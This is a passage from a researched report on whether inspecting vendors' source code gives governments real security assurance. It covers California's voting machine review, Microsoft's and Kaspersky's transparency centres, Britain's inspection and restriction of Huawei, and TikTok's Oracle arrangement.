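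The effects varied by county. According to Goldberg, 37 of the 58 counties already had only one voting machine in each polling place, so the other 21 faced the largest changes. Riverside and San Bernardino, early adopters of electronic voting, might have to return to paper for the primary, according to a newspaper article reproduced by kimalex (2007), a blog about Californian elections. Lake County had bought 50 Hart machines the previous year, one for each polling place. It could keep using them but had 45 days to send the state a security plan.

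### How slowly the flaws disappeared

Vendors had not fixed some flaws that were known before the review. The red team confirmed that a previously reported way for one person to vote several times on a Sequoia touchscreen still worked. The permanent keys were also still there nine months after the Alameda study.

Certification was meant to keep untested software out of elections, but it also delayed repairs to faulty software already in use. Sequoia could not change a permanent key without changing the machine's software, which would then need to be certified again. It proposed that the state buy its newer systems instead. Diebold's representative told the hearing that the company had newer software with federal approval, but California had not yet certified it.

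On 31 December 2009, Bowen's office was still revising the conditions for the Diebold and Sequoia versions that the researchers had examined. The state approved a newer Sequoia system in October 2008 but let San Francisco and Alameda combine it with the old one. It was still extending these arrangements in February 2013, according to the California Secretary of State. The state withdrew its last approvals for Sequoia's and Diebold's equipment on 27 August 2019, twelve years after the review. Counties may have stopped using the equipment earlier, but the conditions Bowen imposed for the 2008 elections appear to have become a long-term substitute for repairing the software.

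Ohio's Secretary of State commissioned a similar study in 2007, called EVEREST, in which academics and consultants read source code and attacked the equipment. Their 334-page final report is dated 14 December 2007, according to Lucas (2024), a reading list on election security. The researchers found critical security failures in all the systems they examined, which came from Hart, ES&S and Premier (the new name for Diebold's voting business). California's review had not included ES&S's main voting system, so EVEREST showed that the problems extended beyond the three vendors California had studied.

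### What the rules require today

California's Secretary of State still has the power that Bowen used. *Elections Code section 19232* requires the state to review voting systems periodically and allows it to withdraw approval after six months' notice, or less if there is good cause. *California Statutes § 19201 Conditional approval* expressly allows the state to decertify a system and then approve it again under conditions, as Bowen did. California's own certification tests now include a source code review and red-team attacks. Vendors must also place a copy of an approved system's code in escrow, where the state can get it if necessary. Under a 2013 law, the state no longer has to rely on federal certification.

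Federal certification remains voluntary unless a state requires it. Laboratories accredited by the US Election Assistance Commission review the source code and then build the binary from it themselves, which deals with a problem California's reviewers faced in 2007, when they could not rule out a mismatch between the source code they read and the binary. The commission's 2021 guidelines require that no undetected error in a system's software can cause an undetectable change in an election's result. In practice, this usually means voters mark or check a paper ballot, which officials can recount without trusting the software.

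## What can governments see in Microsoft's and Kaspersky's transparency centres?

Microsoft and Kaspersky invite governments to read their source code, whereas California's vendors risked losing the state's approval if they withheld theirs. Microsoft lets approved agencies read source code for Windows and Office, and Kaspersky lets them read source code for every product that customers run on their own computers. But each company decides who may read its code and under what conditions, and no government appears to have published what it found.

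### Microsoft's Government Security Program

When Microsoft launched its programme in January 2003, some governments were considering Linux, whose source code anyone can read and change. Bekker's *Microsoft Opens Source Code to Some Governments* reported that many observers saw the programme as an attempt to slow the spread of such software among security-conscious agencies. Government users in Germany and France had talked of switching. Cost often mattered to governments at least as much as security.

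NATO signed first, along with Atlas, a Russian organisation acting for the Federal Agency for Governmental Communication and Information. Britain joined soon afterwards. Microsoft considered just over 60 countries eligible, based on their laws and attitudes on intellectual property. It excluded countries under an American trade embargo, such as Cuba and Iraq. It intended the programme for national agencies that specialise in security, and directed local governments to a separate one.

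At first, members could read the code of three versions of Windows. By 2015 the programme also covered Office, SharePoint and a version of Windows for small devices, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Opens Transparency Center in Europe*. Today Microsoft lists Windows, Office, SharePoint, Exchange and SQL Server. It says members can see "select source code" online, so they may not see all of the code that way.

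Members can read the code online or at a transparency centre. From their own offices, officials can sign in to a website called Code Center Premium, where they can search and browse the code but not change it. Microsoft suggests using the site to learn how a feature works, study the company's coding practices, or look for vulnerabilities and confirm suspected ones. At a transparency centre, officials can also run analysis tools on the code. Microsoft usually requires agencies to study the code online before they visit, so they can arrive with specific questions.

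Microsoft offers less for its cloud services, which run on its own computers. Members can get technical documents and talk to engineers, but this part of the programme excludes source code, according to Microsoft's *Technical Data*. A government that moves its email from its own Exchange server to Microsoft's cloud may therefore lose access to source code and get documents instead. In 2023 Microsoft planned to extend the programme to its Azure cloud, according to its *Expand Government Security Program for Azure services*.

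### Five centres announced, four in operation

Microsoft announced its transparency centres in 2013, the year Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of American surveillance. Press reports had alleged that Microsoft built backdoors for US agencies and told the agencies about flaws in Windows before fixing them. According to OnMSFT, a site that covers Microsoft, the company's general counsel, Brad Smith, called the US government an "advanced and persistent threat", a term security specialists usually apply to hackers. Microsoft said governments could use the centres to confirm that its code contained no backdoors, though reading code cannot rule out a well-disguised one.

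Microsoft opened the first centre at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington, in 2014 and the second in Brussels in June 2015. It announced another in Beijing in September 2016, then opened centres in Singapore and Brasília that October. *Microsoft opens up source code, offers cyber security expertise to governments* (Siew, 2016) counted Beijing as open by then, but two weeks later Microsoft (2016) still described it only as announced. According to Microsoft's current overview, *Government Security Program*, four of these five centres remain, but the overview does not name the cities.

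Membership has grown faster than the number of centres. When the Brussels centre opened, Microsoft counted 42 agencies from 23 governments and international organisations. It now counts more than 100 agencies from over 40 governments and organisations.

### Kaspersky's Global Transparency Initiative

Kaspersky had to reassure customers about its handling of data as well as its code. An antivirus program can examine almost every file on a computer, and Kaspersky's can also send suspicious files to the company for analysis if the customer agrees. The initiative that Kaspersky announced in October 2017 therefore covered both code and data. *Kaspersky Really Wants People and Governments to Trust It Again* (Meyer, 2017) reports that the company promised a review of its source code by "an internationally recognized authority" early the next year, outside checks on its data processing, and rewards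 of up to $100,000 for researchers who reported flaws.

On 13 November 2018 Kaspersky began processing European users' suspicious files in Zurich, where it also opened its first transparency centre. By 2022 it had moved the files of users in the Americas, the Middle East and much of Asia there too. But Kaspersky says its data services, which also handle usage statistics, still include data centres in Russia and China. Moving a file to Switzerland also does not prevent someone in Moscow from opening it remotely. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security raised this problem in its *Final Determination*, the 2024 decision to ban Kaspersky's software.

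It is unclear whether Kaspersky kept all its early promises. In May 2018 its founder, Eugene Kaspersky, told Fortune (2018) that an independent organisation would supervise the Swiss data and that the company would log every access to it. The company also planned to move the assembly of its software. Kaspersky's *Five years of Transparency* (2023) lists six main parts of the initiative, and neither the move nor the supervisor is among them. The company has since listed "independent analysis of source code" among its measures, without naming the reviewer or giving the results.

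Kaspersky now lists 13 centres. Four are in western Europe (Zurich, Madrid, Rome and Utrecht) and four in Asia (Singapore, Tokyo, Seoul and Kuala Lumpur). The others are in São Paulo, Bogotá, Riyadh, Istanbul and Kigali. Its North American centre opened in New Brunswick, Canada, moved to Woburn, Massachusetts, in 2022 and has since closed. Not every centre offers a code review. Visitors to Rome and Utrecht get only an overview of the company's engineering and data handling. When Kaspersky announced the Kigali centre, it said the centre would offer an overview and a live demonstration of a review.

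Where Kaspersky does offer code reviews, visitors choose among three levels. The simplest, called the "blue piste" after an easy ski run, offers the same kind of overview and is also available remotely. At the deepest level, visitors examine the most critical parts of the source code. Until July 2023, Kaspersky showed only the code of its main products. It then added the code of all its other products that customers run on their own computers.

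### What the outside audits test

Kaspersky also pays outside auditors, who apply different standards:

| Standard | What it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Whether Kaspersky has suitable controls, on a given date, against unauthorised changes to its virus-detection rules | Whether the controls work over time |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Whether those controls worked over a period, most recently August 2025 to July 2026 | Harmful changes that the company itself authorises |
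| ISO 27001 | Whether Kaspersky properly manages the security of its data services | Whether its products contain vulnerabilities or backdoors |
| Common Criteria | Whether a product's security functions meet defined requirements | Anything outside those requirements |

Suppose a Kaspersky manager ordered a new detection rule that flagged any document containing a certain missile's name as suspicious. If the right people approved the rule and the release system recorded it, a SOC 2 auditor could correctly report that the controls had worked, even if customers' computers were sending those documents to Kaspersky. The US Commerce Department worried about this kind of misuse because Kaspersky can change its detection rules every day.

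Visitors to the transparency centres can examine the detection rules and past updates, so they could in principle find the missile rule. But an inspection can't cover updates released after it.

These certificates also do little to distinguish Kaspersky from other security vendors. The Tyrol Chamber of Commerce found that all 14 vendors in its 2025 study complied with SOC 2 Type 2 and had ISO 27001 certification for their cloud or data services. It advised customers to check what each certificate covered.

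### What happens on a visit

Anyone who wants to visit a Kaspersky centre applies by email. The company accepts government bodies responsible for cybersecurity, along with current and prospective business customers. It says it may admit academics, journalists and security researchers in future. It refuses any intelligence or law enforcement agency with the mandate or ability to carry out cyberattacks. That rule appears to exclude GCHQ, the agency that oversaw the inspection of Huawei's code and employs some of the people most likely to recognise a hidden backdoor.

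Microsoft admits only governments and international organisations to its programme. An agency joins through its local Microsoft representative, and its officials receive confidential material under the programme's terms.

At a Kaspersky centre, the company's experts guide visitors through the code. Depending on the level of review, visitors can read the source code, records of Kaspersky's security tests, and a list of the components in each product. They can also rebuild a product to compare it with the public release. The review is read-only, and Kaspersky says it will stop anyone who tries to change the code and will report abuse to the police.

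Reports differ on whose tools visitors to Microsoft's centres may use. Siew wrote that governments could bring their own to the Singapore centre. But FOSS Force, a website that promotes free software, reported in *Redmond Fights FOSS Openness With 'Transparency' Centers* that visitors to the Brussels centre had to use tools supplied by Microsoft. The rules may have varied between centres or changed between 2015 and 2016. The difference matters because a government may not want a vendor to know what its scanners look for.

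Visitors evidently cannot take the code away. According to Microsoft's *New Beijing Transparency Center announced*, the setting keeps the company's products "proprietary and protected", and Kaspersky provides its material "strictly for consultation purposes only". An inspector who thinks of a new test a month after visiting Kaspersky has to ask to come back, whereas HCSEC's inspectors had Huawei's code in their own building and could return to it the next day.

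### Sixty-seven visits, seven reviews

Kaspersky has published several totals for its centres, but has described them differently each time:

| Date | Total since 2018 |
|---|---|
| June 2022 | Over 25 visits |
| June 2023 | Briefings for nearly 60 "requesting parties" |
| End of 2023 | 60 "reviews" of products |
| June 2026 | 67 visits and seven product reviews |

The 60 "reviews" were probably visits. ITVARnews' *Kaspersky expands its network of Transparency Centers* (2022) reported over 25 visits in total, and Kaspersky's *Global Transparency Initiative* reported 34 more for a period that seems to have run from July 2022 to the end of 2023. Together these make about 60. Of these sources, only the latest, Kaspersky (2026), counts reviews and visits separately.

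If the totals are comparable, Kaspersky had about 34 visits in those 18 months but only about seven more between then and its latest count, even though it opened three new centres in 2024 and 2025. Its target for 2024 was at least five visits. Its seven product reviews amount to roughly one a year. HCSEC completed 42 product evaluations in 2019, though the two organisations may define a review differently.

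Microsoft has published less about how governments use its centres. In 2015 it said that "several governments" had visited its Redmond centre in the first year. Its membership figures count all the agencies that are allowed to read the code, not only those that have read it.

The companies do not say how long a typical visit lasts either. In 2003 Microsoft offered stays of one or two weeks in Redmond. Blaze and colleagues thought a reviewer could read 100 lines an hour under the best conditions. At that rate, five people working full-time for two weeks could read 40,000 lines, or 4 per cent of a million-line program, and Windows has many millions of lines. Visitors therefore have to choose a small part of the code, though Microsoft's members can also prepare and follow up online.

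### Has any government published a finding?

No government appears to have published the results of a code review at either company's centres. Kaspersky's website carries endorsements from government agencies in Vietnam, India, Indonesia and Thailand, but Kaspersky says these agencies took part in its training programme, which teaches officials how to assess software. The US Commerce Department published its reasons for banning Kaspersky's products, but they concerned Russia's power over the company and the software's access to customers' computers, not the results of a code review.

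This silence is some evidence against a crude backdoor in the Windows code that Microsoft shows to governments. More than 100 agencies can search that code, and some work for governments that would like to embarrass an American company. But an agency that found a backdoor might prefer to keep quiet and use it. The silence is much weaker evidence about Kaspersky, because so few visitors have reviewed its products. For either company, it is almost no evidence against a well-disguised backdoor.

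Visitors may have found ordinary vulnerabilities and reported some privately, and the companies may have fixed them. But without published results, a country that cannot afford its own review cannot learn from anyone else's. By contrast, any government or customer could read California's reports on its voting machines or the Oversight Board's reports on Huawei.

Kaspersky publishes more about the flaws that independent researchers find. By the end of 2023 it had paid $81,750 for 59 reports of vulnerabilities, which it described as minor. The transparency centres have not yet admitted security researchers as a group, so most of those who reported flaws presumably found them without seeing the source code.

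### The 2025 comparison of 14 vendors

The Tyrol Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses in western Austria, commissioned its study after members asked about transparency in the security industry. MCI, a university of applied sciences in Innsbruck, reviewed the vendors' documents with legal experts. AV-Comparatives, a laboratory that tests antivirus software, examined what the products sent over the internet and helped write the report. Peter Stelzhammer, the speaker of the chamber's IT security group, co-founded AV-Comparatives, so the laboratory was not entirely separate from the chamber.

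Kaspersky matched industry norms in 39 of the assessment's 60 categories and exceeded them in 18. In January 2026 it announced that it "leads" the assessment, having met or exceeded industry benchmarks in 57 categories. But it acknowledged in its *Calculation methodology for the whitepaper “Protection beyond detection”* that the study did not rank products.

The laboratory's traffic tests were a useful alternative to a transparency centre, because the vendors did not control them. The testers installed each product on an ordinary computer and recorded what it sent while they browsed websites, opened clean and malicious files, and left the machine idle for 24 hours. Some products uploaded the entire contents of harmless files. The testers could not read some products' encrypted traffic, and a product could behave differently after its next update. But this kind of test can catch a vendor sending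 data that its privacy policy does not mention, without anyone having to read the code.

### What voluntary access is worth

Transparency centres are most useful to a government with a specific question. If an agency notices that its Windows computers regularly contact an unfamiliar internet address, for example, its officials could search the code for that address and see what the program sends and why. This could take days, whereas looking for every possible backdoor might take years.

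Access to the code may also deter wrongdoing. An employee who adds a backdoor to Windows has to consider that an official in any of dozens of countries might find it. Online access is probably a better deterrent than a centre, because officials can look without booking a visit. There is no direct evidence of this effect, and it would be hard to measure. Deterrence also depends on the company selling the same code that it shows. Visitors can check this at Kaspersky, but Microsoft does not advertise such a check as part of its programme.

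Membership of Microsoft's programme has more than doubled since 2015, so governments evidently see some value in it. But members also receive information about new threats and vulnerabilities, which some agencies may want more than the code. At Kaspersky, the overview has been the most popular kind of visit. Most visitors there seem to have come for an explanation of how the company works, which may have reassured them, but they did not inspect the products.

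FOSS Force argued that anyone suspicious enough to inspect a vendor's code should not inspect it in a building the vendor controls. It said inspectors should read and compile the code in their own laboratory, then compare the result with the product on sale. HCSEC tried this with Huawei's help and took years to get a match for a single product. Few governments could therefore do it for all the software they use.

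The objection also matters less when visitors find something wrong. Kaspersky is unlikely to have invented a serious flaw, so visitors who discover one on its computers have little reason to doubt it. But if they find nothing, they have to trust that Kaspersky showed them the right code and that its tools worked properly. The company's staff can also see which parts of the code the visitors asked about.

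## Why were vendors restricted although their code could be inspected?

Britain ordered Huawei out of its 5G networks while HCSEC was still inspecting the company's code. The United States banned Kaspersky's software after the company had opened its transparency centres. Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or lose it, although TikTok had offered to let the American software company Oracle inspect its code. In all three cases, officials worried about who would control the product after the inspection. American sanctions, which had made Huawei's equipment harder to inspect, were a more immediate cause of Britain's decision.

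### How American sanctions reached Banbury

In January 2020 the inspectors' findings led Britain to restrict Huawei, but not to ban it, even though the Oversight Board had given only limited assurance two years in a row. Operators could use Huawei for up to 35 per cent of the 5G and full-fibre networks that connect customers, but not in the core, where a network carries out its most sensitive functions. They also had to follow a risk strategy that the NCSC had designed around HCSEC's work.

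The United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology, in May 2019. This did less damage than it might have because in most cases the restrictions covered only products with more than 25 per cent American content, Huawei had stockpiled parts, and its subsidiary HiSilicon could design replacement chips. HCSEC had begun examining the modified products by December 2019, and the NCSC expected to be able to manage the changes.

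On 15 May 2020 the United States extended the restrictions to the tools used to make Huawei's components. A Huawei-designed chip with no American parts could now fall under the sanctions if Huawei had designed it with controlled American software or a factory had made it with American equipment. The rule applied to Huawei's existing designs as well as new ones.

American export restrictions also stopped Britain from inspecting Huawei's products properly. HCSEC was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the Entity List, so Huawei could no longer send it affected equipment, or even designs and binaries, without an American licence. The NCSC concluded that its strategy for managing Huawei was not viable while the restrictions lasted.

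That problem had a legal solution. On 1 November 2020 Huawei transferred HCSEC to Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, a company that was not on the Entity List. According to Companies House's *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*, the company had existed since January. The HCSEC Oversight Board called the transfer "the only option to sustain HCSEC's operation". Huawei remained the indirect owner, and the rules protecting the inspectors' independence did not change.

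The effect on Huawei's products was harder to deal with. Huawei could replace its own chips with general-purpose ones from other companies, but engineers normally choose the hardware at the start of a design. Based on the Huawei software it had seen, the NCSC did not trust the company to fit new chips into old products safely. The United States could also easily extend the sanctions to those chips. Huawei's other choice was to make chips without American technology, but it would first have to create new design software and factory equipment, which the NCSC thought would normally take decades.

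Even if Huawei succeeded, HCSEC would have to inspect the new tools. Chip-design software turns an engineer's description of a chip into a circuit layout, much as a compiler turns source code into a binary. A fault in either tool can affect everything made with it. HCSEC had about 40 staff and had already struggled with Huawei's ordinary build tools. The NCSC thought that gaining confidence in the new equipment would be extremely challenging and that "it may be impossible".

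The NCSC therefore advised operators not to use Huawei's redesigned 5G equipment. It made a temporary exception for fibre broadband because Nokia was the only other established supplier and depending on one company seemed even riskier, not because of the quality of Huawei's fibre code. The NCSC said that in almost any other circumstance it would have recommended excluding Huawei's new fibre equipment too.

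The NCSC also advised against removing Huawei equipment from all of Britain's networks, and its revised strategy still covered 5G equipment that operators had already installed. On 14 July 2020 ministers went further and announced that operators would have to remove all Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027.

### The legal direction of 2022

The announcement had no legal force until Parliament passed the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021. In October 2022 the government used the Act to send a binding direction to 35 operators. Some of them did not use Huawei at all, but the government thought they were large or regionally important enough to create a risk if they started. The UK government's *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003* set these main deadlines:

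| Date | What operators had to do |
|---|---|
| 14 October 2022 | Stop installing Huawei equipment in 5G networks, except to maintain what was already there |
| 28 January 2023 | Stop using Huawei in mobile networks serving sites significant to national security |
| 31 July 2023 | Limit Huawei to 35 per cent of 5G access networks |
| 31 October 2023 | Limit Huawei to 35 per cent of full-fibre access networks |
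| 31 December 2023 | Remove Huawei from core functions |
| 31 December 2025 | Remove Huawei's high-capacity transmission equipment from the core |
| 31 December 2027 | Remove Huawei from 5G networks entirely |

According to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022), ministers delayed the deadlines for the core and fibre because a few operators might otherwise have had network failures. In October 2024 the minister Chris Bryant said that only the 2025 and 2027 deadlines remained, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Huawei* (2024). He did not say how much equipment the operators had removed.

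Inspection continued for the equipment that the direction still allowed. From April 2023 an operator could use this equipment only after an evaluation, which the government expected HCSEC to carry out. The operator also had to be satisfied that the equipment was at least comparable in quality and security to other vendors' products. But HCSEC had examined only Huawei's products, so it is unclear what evidence an operator could have used for the comparison.

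Under the same rule, operators could not install updates until someone had evaluated them. Operators had warned that this could delay urgent repairs, so the final version let them install an emergency patch and then seek the government's agreement to keep it.

Some operators told the government that they could not identify the equipment affected by the sanctions, according to the UK government's *Proposals to issue a designation notice and designated vendor direction for Huawei* (2022). The government banned that equipment immediately anyway and said the NCSC would help operators identify it. The ban also covered new installations in fibre networks, ending an exception the NCSC had made in 2020.

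### What became of HCSEC?

The Oversight Board's June 2021 report appears to be the last one published. City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, citing the Telegraph, said that Nadine Dorries, then the responsible minister, had decided to shelve the next one. HCSEC was still working in Banbury at that point.

The 2022 direction still depended on HCSEC. The government wrote that no other arrangement offered a comparable reduction in risk. If HCSEC could no longer do the evaluations, ministers expected to make the operators responsible for them.

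By June 2024 the Oversight Board itself no longer existed. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the Board's work had ended and that "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced it, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. Outsiders cannot tell whether the new arrangements are stronger, because the department does not appear to have since published anything like the staff numbers, audit results and detailed criticism of Huawei that the Board published.

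HCSEC's parent company still exists. It filed accounts for 2024 and confirmed its details in December 2025, according to CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*. These filings do not show whether HCSEC still inspects products, or how many.

In *The UK Telecoms Lab’s role in national security* (Le Maistre, 2026), Joanna Cavan, who runs the lab, says it looks for vulnerabilities and works with all the vendors and operators in Britain's critical telecoms networks. Because it does not concentrate on one vendor, the lab could in principle compare Huawei with its rivals, which HCSEC never could.

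### Kaspersky and the power to change a customer's computer

In July 2017 Eugene Kaspersky told the Associated Press that his company would show its source code to the American government. But on 13 September the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to find Kaspersky's products on their systems and prepare to remove them.

The department's reasons did not depend on finding anything wrong in the code. It cited ties between some Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, and Russian laws that let intelligence agencies demand help from companies and intercept communications crossing Russian networks. It also noted that antivirus software has broad access to files and high privileges on a computer. Antivirus software needs both to find and remove malicious programs, so Kaspersky could not give them up and still sell a useful product.

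Kaspersky said in October 2017 that its software had detected hacking tools on a customer's home computer in the United States in 2014 and uploaded an archive containing them to the company for analysis. The archive turned out to include secret American government material. Kaspersky said it deleted the files and gave them to nobody else, while American press reports alleged that Russian intelligence had used the company's software to search for secrets. If Kaspersky's account is right, the program worked as designed, and someone reading the code would have seen an ordinary antivirus feature. They could not have learned from the code what the company's staff would do with the files.

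In June 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended the ban to private customers. Kaspersky had to stop new American sales on 20 July and stop updating existing customers' software on 29 September. The bureau warned that Kaspersky could install malicious software on customers' computers or withhold important updates. It concluded that no safeguards short of a ban would be enough.

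Kaspersky replied that the decision rested on the "present geopolitical climate and theoretical concerns" rather than a full evaluation of its products. It had proposed that an independent reviewer check its products, the data it received from customers and the updates it sent them. This proposal addressed the government's concerns much better than a visit to a transparency centre, because the reviewer could also have examined later versions.

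The plan would still have been difficult to carry out. Customers need protection from a new virus within hours, so the reviewer would have had to approve detection rules quickly or leave people exposed. A reviewer could perhaps block a harmful update, but could not make Kaspersky send a necessary one if Moscow ordered the company to stop sending updates.

Kaspersky showed how much power its updates had when it left the American market in September 2024. Its software on many customers' computers removed itself and installed UltraAV, an antivirus program from another company. Kaspersky had emailed customers about the change, saying it wanted to avoid a gap in their protection, but some were surprised to find a program they had not chosen. An inspector who had approved every line of Kaspersky's product that summer would have learned nothing about UltraAV.

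### TikTok's offer to let Oracle inspect everything

TikTok's plan was more ambitious than either company's transparency centres. In August 2022 it sent the American government a draft agreement, part of what it called Project Texas. A separate American subsidiary would control American users' data, and Oracle would store that data and inspect the source code, including the system that recommends videos. Oracle would also build the app from the code it had inspected and deliver it to the app stores. The government would be able to have the service suspended if TikTok broke certain terms. TikTok said it had spent more than $2 billion carrying out the plan.

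If Oracle had built TikTok's app from the source code it inspected, nobody would have needed to match the binary to that code, which HCSEC spent years trying to do for Huawei's products.

But in 2024 David Newman, a senior Justice Department official, told the federal appeals court in Washington that TikTok's code ran to about two billion lines, and that Oracle had estimated it would need three years to review them. At Blaze and colleagues' rate of 100 lines an hour, one person would need about 10,000 years, so Oracle must have expected software to do most of the review. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, would also have kept changing the code during those three years.

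The government also objected that, under the draft, some American data would still have gone to China and ByteDance's executives would still have had influence over the American business. Officials doubted they could monitor whether ByteDance was keeping its promises, and they did not trust it to keep them voluntarily. TikTok answered that the government had stopped negotiating seriously after receiving the draft and had misunderstood how the app worked. For example, it said the recommendation system for American users ran on Oracle's servers in the United States.

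In April 2024 Congress passed a law that gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok. The appeals court upheld it in December 2024, although the government acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw. The Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in January 2025, relying on the risk to Americans' data and not on the risk of manipulation.

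President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement, and the sale was not complete until 22 January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15 per cent of a new American joint venture. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, and other investors hold the rest.

The arrangement treats the recommendation algorithm differently from ordinary software. TikTok's system learns from what people watch, so its source code alone does not determine which videos it will recommend. The joint venture is to retrain the system on American users' data, test it and update it, while Oracle keeps it on American servers. But White House officials said in 2025 that the venture would lease a copy of ByteDance's algorithm. The 2024 law prohibits a sale after which the two sides cooperate on operating a recommendation algorithm, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee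 on China, worried that a licence could leave the app dependent on ByteDance. Trump had already declared that the deal satisfied the law.

Oracle still reviews the source code under the new arrangement. The government had thought Oracle's inspection inadequate while ByteDance controlled the app, but accepted it once American investors controlled the company that issues the updates. By then, Oracle also owned part of the business it was inspecting.

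### Who controls the next version?

Suppose an inspector reads the login check from the beginning of this report on Monday and finds nothing wrong with it. On Tuesday the vendor sends an update that makes the check also accept "copperkettle". The inspector's finding was correct, but it no longer applies to the program customers are running.

One remedy is to inspect every update before anyone installs it, as Britain required for Huawei. That can work for telephone networks because the operators decide when to install new software and can usually wait. But antivirus rules change daily and install automatically, and TikTok's code was changing faster than Oracle could have read it. The argument about updates is therefore much stronger against Kaspersky and TikTok than against Huawei.

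Inspection also cannot ensure that a vendor keeps supporting its product. In Huawei's case, this risk came from the American government as well as the Chinese government. The NCSC feared that further American sanctions could stop Huawei from repairing equipment in Britain, and recommended that Britain develop its own ability to maintain that equipment.

On its own, however, this argument applies to every vendor. Microsoft can change Windows on hundreds of millions of computers, and American law can also require companies to help intelligence agencies. A government that bans Kaspersky but keeps Windows must also believe that Russia is more likely than the United States to misuse this power against it. That belief may well be reasonable for Britain or the United States, but it is based on intelligence, law and past behaviour, and source code provides little evidence for or against it.

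The UK government's *Designation Notice under section 105Z8 of the Communications Act 2003* said that China carried out cyberattacks against Britain and could use its laws to make companies and their employees help. An employee might have to obey without Huawei's knowledge, so even an honest company could not promise that its products were safe. The notice concluded that someone could embed "covert and malicious functionality" in Huawei's equipment, but did not say that anyone had done so.

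The notice also relied on HCSEC's findings about poor engineering. Careful code would have removed that reason for restricting Huawei, but not the others.

### Was the inspection of Huawei working?

Huawei told the government that its products already received more scrutiny than its rivals' and that no evidence showed they were worse. It said the risks applied to other vendors too, so the rules should cover the whole industry. The government replied that Huawei's combination of risks was significantly greater and that it could not manage those risks by treating all vendors alike.

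There is good evidence that politics, especially American politics, determined the timing of Britain's restrictions on Huawei. A July 2020 headline in TelcoTitans' *All National Security Council (NSC) articles* described Britain as retreating under "unrelenting" American pressure. Ministers already knew about China's intelligence law and Huawei's bad code when they decided to keep the company that January, so neither can explain why they changed their minds six months later. The new American sanctions can explain the change, and without them Britain would probably have kept its 35 per cent limit for some time.

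But the sanctions also created a real technical problem. Even a British official who did not care about pleasing Washington would have had to ask how 40 people could inspect chips made with tools that did not yet exist. Both explanations of Britain's decision can be true, because the United States had caused the technical problem.

Whether inspection worked depends on its purpose. In 2021 the HCSEC Oversight Board still described HCSEC as effective, and expected a new security law to let the NCSC give better assurance about Huawei's equipment. The inspectors had got individual flaws fixed but had not improved Huawei's engineering in general. Even a thorough improvement could not have shown how Huawei would respond to an order from Beijing.

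The inspectors' success may even have hurt Huawei. *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), by the American law firm Skadden, observed that HCSEC's findings strengthened American officials' concerns. Huawei had opened its code to build trust, but doing so gave its critics detailed evidence of a kind its rivals never had to provide.

The delays in enforcing the TikTok law also weaken the American government's case. If Chinese control of the app was an urgent danger, it is hard to explain why the president let it continue for a year after the legal deadline. But governments can neglect real dangers, so the delay does not prove that this one was imaginary.

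### The new powers of 2026

Britain is extending the approach it took with Huawei to other industries. In August 2026 the government proposed amendments to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers order companies to stop buying from a supplier, or to disable or remove its products. The powers would cover data centres, energy, water, transport and health, among other sectors. Townsend (2026), in *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure*, linked the amendments to a rise in supply-chain attacks, in which hackers reach victims through a supplier.

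Proposed amendments would let ministers keep a vendor's name secret. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reports that ministers would normally have to announce each order and name the company that received it, but not the vendor. They could forbid the recipient to discuss the order, and would not have to send the vendor a copy. On national security grounds, they could also skip consulting the vendor. The government would tell Parliament each year how many orders it had issued and which sectors they affected. The House of Lords was due to consider the amendments in September.

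A vendor that does not know about an order cannot respond by offering its code for inspection. Consultation was of some use in 2022, when operators' objections led the government to exempt antennas that posed no security threat and to change the rule on emergency patches. Secrecy may sometimes be necessary to protect an intelligence source, but it also makes it harder to discover when ministers have misunderstood a product.

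In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would let it identify countries that pose cybersecurity concerns and list high-risk suppliers connected to them. Mobile operators would then have 36 months to remove those suppliers' equipment from the most important parts of their networks, and the rules could extend to other critical sectors. Before the proposal, the EU had mostly relied on persuasion. By the time City A.M. reported on HCSEC's missing reports, ten member states had restricted or banned Huawei.

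The Commission's proposal named no company, but Huawei objected that it would exclude suppliers based on their country of origin rather than on evidence and technical standards. The Commission had deliberately included what it calls non-technical risks, such as a foreign government's power over a supplier. Huawei could not resolve that concern by opening all its code to European inspectors.

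## Can inspection leak secrets or help attackers?

Vendors have reasons to fear inspection even if they have nothing to hide. An inspector could steal their trade secrets. A government that finds a flaw could use it to break into other customers' systems instead of getting it fixed. If inspectors publish what they find, criminals can read it too.

### Theft of the code

When Microsoft announced its Beijing transparency centre, Fortune (2016) raised the possibility that China would steal or copy the company's technology. It mentioned that American prosecutors had recently charged a Chinese developer with stealing source code from IBM for a government body. The developer, Xu Jiaqiang, pleaded guilty the following year, but he had got the code as an IBM employee, not as an inspector.

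Windows source code has leaked after Microsoft shared it with other companies. In February 2004, part of the Windows 2000 code appeared online, apparently from Mainsoft, a company that had licensed it. Within days, someone had used it to find a flaw in Internet Explorer. In June 2017, Microsoft confirmed that a website had obtained Windows 10 code from its Shared Source Initiative, which supplies code to computer makers and other partners. Microsoft's programme for governments grew out of that initiative, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft to let national governments review source code*. However, governments may not disclose, alter or recompile the code.

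Nobody appears to have traced a leak of source code to HCSEC, California's review or a transparency centre. HCSEC's record is the most impressive of these, because it kept copies of Huawei's code for years. California's inspectors were more careful with Diebold's code than the company had been. In 2003, four years before the review, an activist found the code on a Diebold server that anyone on the internet could open.

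### Russia's reviews of Western software

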